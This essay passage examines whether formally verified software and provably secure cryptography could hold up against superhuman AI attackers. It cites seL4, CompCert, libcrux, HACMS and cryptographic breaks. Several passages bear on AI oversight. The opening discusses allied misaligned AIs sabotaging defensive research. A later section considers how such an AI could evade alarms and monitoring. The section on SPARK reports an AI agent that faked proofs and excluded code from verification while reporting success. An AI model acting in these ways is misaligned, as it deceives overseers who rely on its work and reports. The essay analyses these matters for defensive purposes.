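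A hostile AI assigned to defensive work could also do it poorly. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AIs take over the world. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out that the defensive technology in this scenario would come from AIs that were allied with one another. Those AIs could fail to produce the technology that would stop them. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, suggested having human experts draw up their own list of the best defensive projects. If the list included a great idea that the AI had missed, developers would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what was suspicious. He noted that OpenAI neglects reforms of its own governance that outsiders might rank highly, and that people haven't agreed that this is evidence of bad intent. Davidson's check would also miss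 any withheld idea that human experts couldn't think of themselves.

### The least hardened target

An attacker may also be able to go around a strong defence instead of through it. Gwern quotes the burglar Bill Mason, who mocked people for putting four heavy locks on an oak door next to a glass window. Similarly, a verified database can't protect records that are also stored in an old, unsecured backup.

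Pessimists conclude that securing only some systems helps little. Suppose an attacker needs to break into only one of ten systems and has a 50% chance of breaking into each. The chance that all ten hold is about 0.1%. Making five of them impregnable raises that chance to only about 3%. Making nine impregnable raises it to 50%, and securing the tenth raises it to 100%. Old equipment stays in use for decades, and careful verification can slow a company down while a competitor takes its customers. A superhuman AI could therefore arrive while much of the work is still undone.

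This calculation assumes that the attacker needs to break only one of the ten systems. If the attacker had to break all ten, making one impregnable would be enough to stop the attack. Most real attacks have many possible ways in but a few steps that every route shares, so partial hardening helps most at those steps.

The weakest system must also be useful to the attacker. Taking over an internet-connected doorbell achieves little unless the attacker can use it to reach more valuable systems. Attackers often can, because each compromised machine lets them reach others, and the devices meant to keep parts of a network apart have flaws of their own.

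### How much the famous attacks prove

The hacker's case is persuasive largely because of remarkable attacks such as the one that used the noise of a hard drive. But the public record of such attacks is a biased sample. Researchers win attention and sometimes money by breaking systems, while someone who spends six months failing to break one usually has nothing to publish. Newspapers likewise don't report that a company wasn't hacked. The record therefore doesn't show whether twenty successful attacks came from 25 attempts or 25,000.

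There is also a bias in the other direction. Dullien notes that people who write exploits have incentives not to publish them, and criminals and intelligence agencies want to keep their working attacks secret. The two biases have little bearing on whether holes exist, but they do affect estimates of how hard holes are to find and use, and whether the world can be defended depends on that difficulty.

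Many well-known hardware attacks also need conditions that attackers rarely get. Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, showed that a program can change memory it doesn't write to. To exploit it, an attacker generally has to run code on the target for some time without crashing it, and know exactly what hardware and software the target uses. Cloud servers routinely run strangers' code, but a controller that runs only fixed code from read-only memory doesn't.

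Designers of critical systems can have three computers vote on every result. If random faults give each computer a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, at least two of the three will be wrong at once only about three times in a million. Voting doesn't help if all three have the same design error.

Air gaps have a similar history. Loughry (2024), in *Solving the First-Mile Problem*, observes that almost every report of defeating an air gap ignores how the attacker first gets into the machine. Loughry demonstrates one way to get in from a distance, but says it is far from working on an ordinary laptop.

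Difficulty alone should give defenders little comfort. Gwern quotes the stage magician Teller, who says that a trick fools people when it takes more time, money and practice than they would think worthwhile. Teller and his partner once prepared for weeks to produce 500 live cockroaches from a hat on television. A defender who dismisses an attack as too laborious to attempt makes the same mistake as the audience, and an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself may find the work easy. Lack of access is a better reason for confidence. If a controller has no way to accept new code from outside, an attacker can't create one by working longer and will need somebody in the building.

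### Defences that only delay or detect

Some defences work even though they leak. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* recommends tolerating slow leaks when limiting secret communication with an untrusted data centre. At 5,000 bits per second, copying an AI model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take over three years.

How slow a leak must be to be safe depends on the secret. A 128-bit key would leak in less than a thirtieth of a second at that rate, and in about two minutes even at one bit per second. Defenders can replace keys often, but they can't replace a pathogen design in the same way.

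MIRI adds that an adversary who has to stay hidden is easier to defend against, because the defender can keep adding ways to detect it. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, a 50-step plan has only about an 8% chance of going unnoticed. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for the reliability of a guarantee has the same form, but here the compounding risk falls on the attacker.

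The 8% assumes that the alarms are independent and that the AI can't tell which steps people are watching. A superhuman AI would presumably try to make both assumptions false. Somebody also has to respond in time, which may be impossible if the attack takes minutes and people have to meet before they can act. Once an AI is strong enough to win openly, it no longer needs to avoid detection.

### What the AI would have to know

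A weird machine has no manual, so, as Dullien points out, attackers have to discover what its instructions do while they build the exploit. With commercial software, they can get a copy and practise in private, failing as often as they like. Ruthenis's argument assumes that a superintelligence would have similar opportunities to practise on everything else it attacked.

An AI may be unable to rehearse an attack on many targets. There is no spare copy of a government to practise on, or of a power station that engineers have been modifying for forty years without updating the drawings. The AI could build a simulation, but simulations leave things out, so an attacker who relies on one can be surprised just as a defender can. A failed experiment on the real target might give the attacker away. Persuasion is easier to practise, because an AI that talks to millions of people can experiment at little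 risk.

Superior intelligence can replace some experiments, just as astronomers can predict an eclipse without running one. Nobody knows how far this extends to institutions or living things. Ruthenis's argument is therefore strongest for widely used software and weaker for one-of-a-kind physical systems. Ruthenis has since written that even the best possible hacking might cause a very bad global disaster but would not literally end the world.

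### Whether anyone can test the claim

No experiment could refute the claim that every layer of defence has holes, because a red team can always miss one. Dullien's proof covers one flipped bit, so a hacker can still ask what happens with two. If a system goes unbroken for decades, someone can say it was too simple to count. And no one can directly test what a superintelligence could break into until one exists.

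People can test a claim that specifies the attackers' skill, access, money and time, the kind of system they will get into, and how much harm they will do. If Ruthenis is right, attackers should, as they improve, keep getting into even the most carefully designed systems, including those with proofs, and at falling cost. If systems with proofs hold against much stronger attackers, or fail only when the attacker already has rare access, it will matter less that every layer has holes.

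## What happened to software that was proved correct

Programmers have been running large pieces of software with machine-checked proofs since about 2009, so people have had time to test, attack and criticise this software. The proved parts have mostly not failed, though they should have failed along with everything else if careful design only slows attackers down. The failures cluster at the limits of what the proofs cover, and some were serious.

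### A kernel with a 200,000-line proof

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is an unusually small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor). In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification describes.

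The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel: a specification of what each request should do, a detailed design, and the C code. They proved that the design never does anything the specification rules out, and that the C code never does anything the design rules out. The code therefore follows the specification whatever other programs on the machine do, including malicious ones. As long as the assumptions hold, it also can't crash or enter an endless loop.

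According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code and left out the 1,200 lines that start the machine. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 11 for seL4 itself and the rest for tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. After the team added one large set of features, redoing the proof took another one and a half to two person-years.

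Before the main verification of the kernel's C code began, student projects and work to adapt it to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects. Verification exposed 144 more. Most were typing mistakes or misreadings. For example, one chip returns 255 when no device needs attention, but a line of code checked for zero. Many of these mistakes could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Ordinary use had caught only a tenth of the defects found, although the kernel was young and few people had used it.

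Klein and colleagues listed the parts they assumed were correct: the C compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. Researchers have since shortened that list. The developers of seL4 announced on the blog microkerneldude a proof about the kernel's compiled machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* lists later proofs of security properties and of versions for other processors.

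The developers had no such remedy for the hardware. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in the processors of most computers and phones. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work can affect how long later operations take. A program that measures those times may learn data it has no permission to read. seL4's theorems stayed true because their description of the processor covered the results of instructions but not the work done early. This model gap mattered because keeping programs apart is much of what people want from a kernel.

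More work on the kernel's own code would not have revealed the gap. The developers could extend the proof to the compiler's output because they could inspect it, but manufacturers keep much of a processor's internal design secret.

### CompCert against ordinary compilers

Compilers offer a fairer comparison, because researchers gave proved and unproved ones the same test. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two compilers agreed and a third did not, the third was probably wrong. The C standard leaves the effect of 191 kinds of mistake undefined, and Csmith had to avoid all of them so that each program had a single right answer.

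Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in eleven compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, produced code that evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

One of the eleven was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith exposed six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in the unproved front end, which reads in the program before the proved stages begin. Two more bugs came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description omitted this limit because the developers expected the next tool in the chain to reject anything larger. That tool did reject the faulty programs, so none got through. Yang and colleagues also made CompCert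 crash a handful of times.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's proved stages. These include optimisations, which rewrite a program to make it faster and often go wrong in ordinary compilers. They traced 49 of their 79 GCC bugs to this part, and 75 of 202 in LLVM, another popular compiler. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to some of the trickier parts of the front end. After about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found no wrong code from the version under development in early 2011.

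This is probably the best single piece of evidence for proof, though CompCert optimises less aggressively than GCC and so has fewer chances to go wrong. Csmith's programs also contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, and random search is a weaker test than a determined attacker would be. That last weakness matters less than usual here because, for the proved stages, CompCert's theorem also covers programs that Csmith never generated.

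### Three systems that keep servers in agreement

Large online services keep copies of their data on several computers, which have to agree on the order of changes even when some of them crash or messages go missing. The rules for reaching agreement, or protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, reports 16 bugs found in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that their developers had proved to follow such protocols.

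| Where the bugs lay | Number | An assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code between the program and the network or disk | 11 | One read from the network returns a whole request |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification requires each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashes, the tools will report a failure |
| Protocols | 0 | – |

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Verdi's developers had assumed that a crash never leaves a half-written entry on the disk, and Chapar's developers had assumed that the network never loses or repeats a message. In one case, the proved code itself ran out of memory when a server tried to catch up on more than 500,000 requests. Its logic was correct, but the proof did not account for memory limits. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the connecting code of IronFleet,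 the system with the fewest unproved components.

The bugs in the verification tools complicate the advice to keep a proof checker small, because Fonseca and colleagues found none in the part of the tools that reasons about proofs. IronFleet's bug was in a build script, which stopped reading the prover's output too early and missed a message that the prover had crashed. The script then passed every program, including one that asserted something false.

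One of the specification bugs is disputed. IronFleet handled repeated requests correctly, but Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that it no longer discarded them, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification did not cover this behavior and didn't consider it a bug.

The researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs, so finding none is informative. They also read a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs reported, 12 were in protocols, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems were products with many more features and users, while the proved ones were prototypes. Jones (2017) objected on a system-safety mailing list that the comparison should be with software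 checked by other methods, and asked which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is reasonable, since twenty person-years of testing and review would improve most kernels too, and it can't be answered with the study's data.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the clean protocols to redundancy. A proved part fails only if its programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake that hides it. If each mistake had a one in a hundred chance and the two were independent, both would occur once in ten thousand cases. The mistakes are less independent when the same person writes the program and the specification, because that person may misunderstand the task in the same way twice.

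### The dispute over libcrux

Cryptographic libraries are among the most widely deployed kinds of verified software. The messaging app Signal uses part of one such library, Cryspen's libcrux, to protect messages against future quantum computers. In December 2025, GitHub's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) warned users of a fault that appeared only on some Arm processors. The code that replaced a missing processor instruction had not been proved correct, and it gave wrong results, so two parties could fail to arrive at the same secret key.

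On 5 February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, of the security firm Symbolic Software, published five more vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He acknowledged bugs in unproved parts of libcrux but wrote that nobody had yet found any in the verified code. The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) described three bugs in that code.

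Two were wrong specifications of ML-KEM, a standard method by which two parties agree on a secret key. ML-KEM rounds numbers to make messages shorter and later expands them again. Expanding zero should give zero, but under the specification it could give 832, because somebody had copied a rounding constant from the step above. In both cases, the program that people ran was correct. The third was a false statement inside a proof, that numbers of up to 12 bits would fit into one bit. This was also a copying error.

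A proof checker would normally catch such errors, but the project's settings made it accept the relevant parts without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever turned full checking on. Cryspen's documentation still listed those parts as verified, and Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it.

Symbolic Software argues that even a completed proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. That seems mistaken, because the code did not match that definition. Anyone who had tried to complete the proof would have failed and found the error, much as the seL4 team did 144 times. The failure was therefore in the proof, which nobody had checked.

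Kobeissi's count later grew to thirteen vulnerabilities, according to the abstract of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), with nine in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in Signal's software. Another arose because the programmers assumed a message counter would never run out and start again. One of the four was a false rule about multiplication, which undermined the other proofs that assumed it.

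Kobeissi's firm sells security services, and its posts are openly hostile to Cryspen, but many of the findings are easy to confirm. Cryspen fixed two of the later ones in March and credited the discoverer, as Symbolic Software (2026) noted in an update. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with verified code from Amazon Web Services and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they checked the proofs automatically. Known methods could therefore have prevented most of what went wrong at Cryspen. But protecting the world with proofs would depend on thousands of teams applying those methods, including under commercial pressure.

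The tool hax translates libcrux from the programming language Rust into the language of the proofs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of gap between the original program and the translation. Anyone who relies on the proofs has to trust that translation, so hax is part of the trusted base.

### An AI that met every proof obligation

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet described software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. The software included encryption, secure connections and a messaging client. The prover split the verification into 49,280 small claims, called obligations, and confirmed every one, but the software still had defects.

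One was in FrodoKEM, another method for agreeing on secret keys. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. The obligations for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, such as a calculation that overflows or a read outside the permitted memory, and nobody had proved that the output was right. Philipp found the defect by running the larger versions on test cases with published answers.

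The agent also wrote software for SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. It put two inputs to a key in the wrong order. The opening exchange with another SSH program still worked, and the mistake appeared only when the other program could not read the first encrypted message. As with the sorting program that returns an empty list, no proof obligation ruled out the mistake.

The number of proof obligations is a poor measure of security. Philipp fully proved that a few components produce correct output, including the AES encryption method and several hash functions. For all the quantum-resistant methods and most of the communication protocol code, the proofs ruled out run-time errors and little else. This is still useful, because attackers often exploit memory errors. But someone who reads only that AI "verified" the software might expect much stronger guarantees.

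The agent also cheated by inserting commands that told the prover to assume obligations the agent couldn't prove, then reporting success. When Philipp forbade this, it began to exclude pieces of code from verification instead. Much as at Cryspen, some claims looked proved but had never been checked by a prover. A simple search can list every such command, but a person has to judge which exclusions are legitimate, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, can't be verified in SPARK.

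### The helicopter a red team could not take over

Nearly all of these faults were found through inspection or testing. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid people to attack verified software. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme began in 2012 and aimed to build vehicles that hackers couldn't take over. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

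A red team first took control of the ordinary quadcopter with little difficulty. The researchers then rebuilt its software, writing much of the flight code in languages that prevent common memory errors and proving properties of the most important parts. The red team got the complete source code and six weeks to attack the new version, but failed to take over the aircraft.

In the 2015 test on Little Bird, the red team started from a better position. The engineers had used seL4 to divide an onboard computer into separate compartments. One of these ran an ordinary Linux system, which had not been proved correct, for less critical work such as running a camera. The red team started inside that compartment, which a real attacker would first have had to break into, and again had six weeks. According to Kathleen Fisher, the computer scientist who founded the programme, the red team could neither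 get out of the compartment nor disrupt the helicopter's operation.

Most of the helicopter's software had no full proof of correctness. The engineers proved the component that kept the compartments apart and accepted that attackers might take over other parts of the system. Buterin recommends this arrangement, with a small verified core and insecure edges. When one part of the helicopter's system failed completely, the failure did not spread, even though skilled people with unusual access tried to spread it.

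Still, the test involved only one team, working to a deadline. It also took place in 2015, before the public knew about the processor flaws announced in 2018. On an affected processor, a red team that knew about the flaws might have been able to read data belonging to other compartments. That would not by itself have let the team steer a helicopter, but nobody in 2015 could have listed the flaws among the risks that the test left out.

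### Rust's standard library

The programming language Rust prevents many memory errors by refusing to compile programs that might contain them. Some low-level code can't meet Rust's rules, so programmers may mark functions as "unsafe" and take responsibility for them. Rust's standard library, on which most Rust programs depend, contains about 7,500 such functions. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026), by Cook, Delmas and colleagues, describes a public campaign, begun in November 2024, that offers rewards for proofs about the library. They found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability.

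Most of the results came from an automatic tool that checks all possible inputs to a function at once for any that would cause one of several kinds of memory error. The tool could set up a check for 16,748 of the library's 33,955 functions, and 11,970 passed. The other 4,778 checks failed for reasons including timeouts and features that the tool could not handle. The campaign found lesser problems, including some wrong arithmetic results, missing safety labels and incorrect documentation.

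A large verification campaign found no new vulnerability in the library, whose programmers had relied on a strict language, review and heavy testing. This is reassuring about the library, but it is also some evidence against the strongest argument for proof, Omohundro's claim that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe.

However, the coverage was uneven. About 85% of the functions that passed were neither unsafe themselves nor direct wrappers around unsafe code. The tool skipped 9,635 functions because they work with many types of data, and it does not look for errors that arise when several parts of a program use the same memory at once. Only 989 functions, about 3% of the library, have proofs against a written statement of what they require and guarantee. Developers had already reported more than 74 bugs of the relevant sort in the library over the previous three years.

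A similar effort on other software had a different result. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic researchers had the AI model Claude write proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work exposed bugs that people had missed for years. The most likely explanation for the difference is that few libraries are tested as much as Rust's. If so, proofs help most with software that has had little testing, which is probably most of the world's software.

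### How small the edges are

In these cases, proof did more to move failures to the edges of systems than to eliminate them. This would be a great improvement if the edges were small enough for people to inspect thoroughly. Bhargavan gives figures for HACL\*, an older cryptographic library that both Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated about 135,000 lines of code from a verified source and added 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. In nine years they twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 unproved lines, only 1.3% of the total.

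Suppose that ordinary code of this kind has one serious bug per thousand lines. Without proofs, HACL\* would have about 137. With proofs, and if the specifications are right, it would have about two, and reviewers might well find both. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed mainly at the places where proved and unproved code meet, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Attackers also know to look there, but defenders could fix two bugs before anyone exploits them, which would be much harder with 137.

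Developers have also been proving things that earlier projects had to assume. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google used AI to prove security properties of Signal's software directly from its machine code, so their result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library that AI models wrote, comes with proofs that its machine-level code gives correct results and that its timing reveals no secrets.

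| System | What the proofs cover | What people still have to get right or trust |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009 | 7,500 lines of C | The specification, 1,800 lines of start-up and assembly code, the compiler, the processor |
| HACL\* | About 135,000 lines of generated code | The specifications, 1,800 lines of connecting code, compilers, verification tools, the processor |
| Signal's software in 2026 | Key security properties of its machine code | 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, the proof checker, the processor |

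The 6.5 million lines of the Signal proofs depend on 26,000 lines in which a mistake could invalidate the result. That is about three times as many lines as all of seL4's C code, so reading them carefully would be a large job, but a possible one.

Line counts also leave out the processor, which appears in every row. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and hardly anyone outside the manufacturer can examine its design. Proving machine code correct removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct, but it makes the proof depend more on an accurate description of the processor. The unproved software that these proofs rely on is now small enough for determined people to check, but the hardware is not.

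How much an edge matters also depends on what a failure there can affect. The bugs in Verdi mostly stopped servers from working. Spectre exposed secrets on a vast number of machines at once, because so many had processors with the same kind of design. In the Little Bird test, attackers controlled an entire compartment from the start, and the helicopter was still safe. Shared components are the most worrying for defending the world, because a single unnoticed assumption can fail at the same time everywhere they are used.

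### Counting the systems that never failed

Like the record of famous attacks, the list of known failures leaves out the systems that never failed. The failures it includes aren't a fair sample either. Fonseca and colleagues chose research prototypes, which are likely to have more flaws than finished products, and Kobeissi chose a library whose makers advertised high assurance. Other proved systems may have clean records only because nobody has examined them closely.

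These biases affect the failure rate much more than the location of the failures. Csmith's random programs passed through every stage of CompCert, proved and unproved, and the wrong code came from the unproved stages or from a gap in the processor description. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs. If flaws were as common in the proved parts as elsewhere, both searches would be unlikely to have missed them.

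Even with better records, the failure rate of verified systems would be hard to estimate precisely. Cook and colleagues cite a survey of 32 deployed verified systems. Suppose an investigation found that none of the 32 had ever had a serious security failure. If each system had a 9% chance of failure, a clean record would still turn up about one time in twenty, since 0.91³² is roughly 0.05. The clean record therefore couldn't rule out a 9% failure rate. That rate would also apply only to the attackers these systems had faced, none of whom had superhuman AI.

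## What happened to cryptography that was proved secure

Cryptographers have been writing security proofs since the early 1980s, so their record is longer than that of verified software. Some methods with such proofs were in use all over the world when somebody broke them, years after the proofs appeared.

### How a security proof works

A security proof is about what an attacker can't do, so cryptographers first have to define the attacker and what counts as success. They usually write the definition as a game. In the simplest game for encryption, the attacker picks two messages of equal length, receives an encrypted copy of one of them, chosen by coin toss, and guesses which it is. An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time. The encryption method is secure under this definition if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better.

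The proof then connects the game to a problem that cryptographers assume is hard. For example, a generator is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of bits, and the proof assumes that no realistic program can tell this string from coin tosses. To encrypt a message, the sender flips the message's bits wherever the string has a 1.

Suppose some attacker wins the game 60% of the time. We could use that attacker to test strings by encrypting one of the two messages with each string and checking whether the attacker guesses correctly. If the strings come from the generator, the attacker is right 60% of the time. If they come from coin tosses, the encrypted text is equally random whichever message it contains, so the attacker is right only 50% of the time. After a few hundred strings, we could tell which kind we had. We assumed that nobody can do that, so the attacker can't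 exist.

This kind of argument is called a reduction. It covers every attacker with realistic computing power, including those who use methods nobody has thought of, but only within the game. In this game the attacker sees a single message, so the theorem doesn't apply when someone encrypts two messages with the same key, a mistake that makes this method insecure. The theorem also doesn't rule out an attacker altering a message without reading it.

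A security proof can thus fail in four ways. The definition of security may omit something users need, real attackers may have powers that the model leaves out, the reasoning may contain a mistake, or the problem assumed to be hard may turn out to be easier. The first three resemble failures of software proofs. The fourth is mostly specific to cryptography, because proofs about code seldom depend on an unproved mathematical conjecture.

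### What the definitions left out

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers on a network confirm each other's identity. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analysed it with BAN logic, a set of rules for working out what each participant can justifiably conclude after each message. BAN logic treats encryption as unbreakable, an older approach than proof by reduction. The analysis supported the protocol, apart from a question about whether the computers' keys were up to date.

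Gavin Lowe broke the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol in 1995, 17 years after it was published and six years after it was analyzed with BAN logic. BAN logic assumed that every participant was honest. Outsiders couldn't defeat the protocol, but a dishonest participant could impersonate someone else. The assumption was more natural in 1978, when few computers were connected to strangers' computers. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding one name to one message.

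WPA2, which has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s, is a purer example of an incomplete definition. When a device joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on a key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that attackers could read traffic that WPA2 was supposed to protect.

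Both properties that He and colleagues had proved still held, and the attack never revealed the key. But WPA2 is secure only if a device installs each key once, and the definition did not cover installing keys. The weakness was in the standard itself, so manufacturers who had followed it carefully were affected too.

### SSH and the half-received message

Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre found a weakness in the encryption of the remote-login protocol SSH in 2002. They proposed several repaired versions and proved them secure. In their model, the receiver takes in a complete encrypted message and either accepts or rejects it.

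Real networks deliver messages in pieces, and an SSH receiver has to start processing a message before it has fully arrived. The model used in the security proofs rested on the unstated assumption that an attacker learns nothing from how the receiver behaves in the meantime. Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson showed in 2009 that this assumption was false, even for one of the SSH versions that had been proved secure.

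Their attack was limited. Each attempt against the most popular SSH software had about a one in 262,000 chance of recovering 32 bits of a message, and a failed attempt normally broke the connection. A year later Paterson and Watson published a model in which messages arrive in fragments and proved that another of the 2002 versions is secure in it, so the theory could handle fragments once someone had noticed that they mattered.

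### OCB2's overlooked rule

Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 as a way to keep a message secret and reveal whether anyone had tampered with it. It was unusually fast, came with a security proof, and became part of an international standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed how to forge messages and remarked that OCB2 had been widely believed to be secure "thanks to the provable security proofs". Two more reports followed that autumn. The combined paper by Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), also titled *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that attackers could also recover entire messages.

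Here the mistake was in the reasoning. OCB2 uses a component that has two modes and is secure only if it never receives the same input in both. Rogaway had stated this rule in 2004 but overlooked that OCB2 sometimes breaks it. The component's own proof was sound, and so was the general method of building encryption on such a component, but nobody had properly checked that OCB2 met the condition for combining them.

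The basic forgery against OCB2 always succeeded and took hardly any computation. The repair adds only one elementary operation per message, and the versions before and after OCB2 do not have the flaw. Rogaway's web page *OCB* now marks OCB2, the 2004 version, "Buggy! Don't use this."

Nobody had found the error in fourteen years, despite the attention OCB2 received. Another team had published an argument that OCB2 was secure under weaker assumptions than Rogaway's, and agreed after the break that their argument needed to be reconsidered. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein called the story "terrifying" on the day the news spread (Bernstein, 2018). The OCB2 break is more troubling for the proof-oriented outlook than the WPA2 or SSH cases, because this time the theorem itself was false.

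### When the hard problem becomes easier

SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, designed to resist future quantum computers. Its designers submitted it to NIST, the US standards agency, in 2017. It had a proof that breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem assumed to be hard. In 2022, weeks after NIST advanced SIKE to the next round of its selection process, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a fast way to solve that problem. Their attack broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single ordinary processor core. The proof was still valid, but it no longer showed that SIKE was secure, because its assumption was false.

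AI has since begun to find such weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that researchers had developed with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant method for signing documents, and the other applied to a reduced version of the cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use. Two months later, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI might break the mathematical assumptions used to encrypt messages and web traffic.

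On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had made the discoveries independently of each other while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind part of the internet's cryptography, so they are as old as the methods. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said they pose no immediate threat to the public.

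The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have not said which cryptographic methods are affected or how much computing an attack would take, so outsiders can't tell whether a problem assumed to be hard has been solved or has only become somewhat easier, or whether the affected cryptography had a security proof.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a National Security Agency (NSA) notice that described "a significant threat" from the discoveries together with quantum computing. The two descriptions are compatible, because adversaries already store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If a secret has to last twenty years, an attack that becomes practical in ten endangers it now. Changing the encryption protects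 future messages but not copies that adversaries have already collected.

So the speed of replacement matters. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. A presidential order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest.

The replacements rest on assumptions too. NIST's main post-quantum standards assume that certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, are hard to solve. On 30 November Anthropic published other AI-assisted results about such lattices. It says these results are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped create the theory of security proofs, examined the results in *In the age of AI and quantum computing,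 we need more cryptography* (2026). She points out that the new attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size and that attacks by ordinary computers have not improved. Anthropic nevertheless said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The NSA's guidance still recommends the lattice-based standards.

Goldwasser, whose company sells encryption products, thinks that cryptography earns trust by withstanding attacks and by changing when one succeeds. She wants discoveries to be disclosed carefully but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. She also hopes that AI will help prove how hard a system is to break. Such a proof would replace the assumption that the system is hard to break with a theorem, which no attacker could overturn, however intelligent.

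Until then, engineers can combine two methods that depend on different problems, so that an attacker has to solve both. If each problem independently had a 5% chance of being solved within ten years, the chance of both being solved would be one in 400. A superhuman AI mathematician would make them less independent, because it could work on both.

### Koblitz and Menezes against "provable security"

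Two mathematicians questioned the value of security proofs long before most of these breaks. Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes posted *Another Look at "Provable Security"* in 2004. They objected first to the name, because most people take "proved secure" to mean that nobody can break the system, whereas the theorem only relates the difficulty of breaking it to the difficulty of solving another problem. Koblitz and Menezes preferred the term "reductionist security argument".

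They also argued that many reductions give little assurance at the key sizes people use. In the generator example, an attacker's success carries over in full to the test of strings, but many reductions are looser. Suppose the best known solution to a problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and the reduction turns an attack of *T* steps into a solution of 2⁶⁰ × *T* steps. The theorem then excludes only attacks of fewer than 2⁶⁸ steps, and a rich adversary can carry out that many. Designers could compensate with longer keys, but these slow a system down, so they often keep the short keys and cite the proof anyway.

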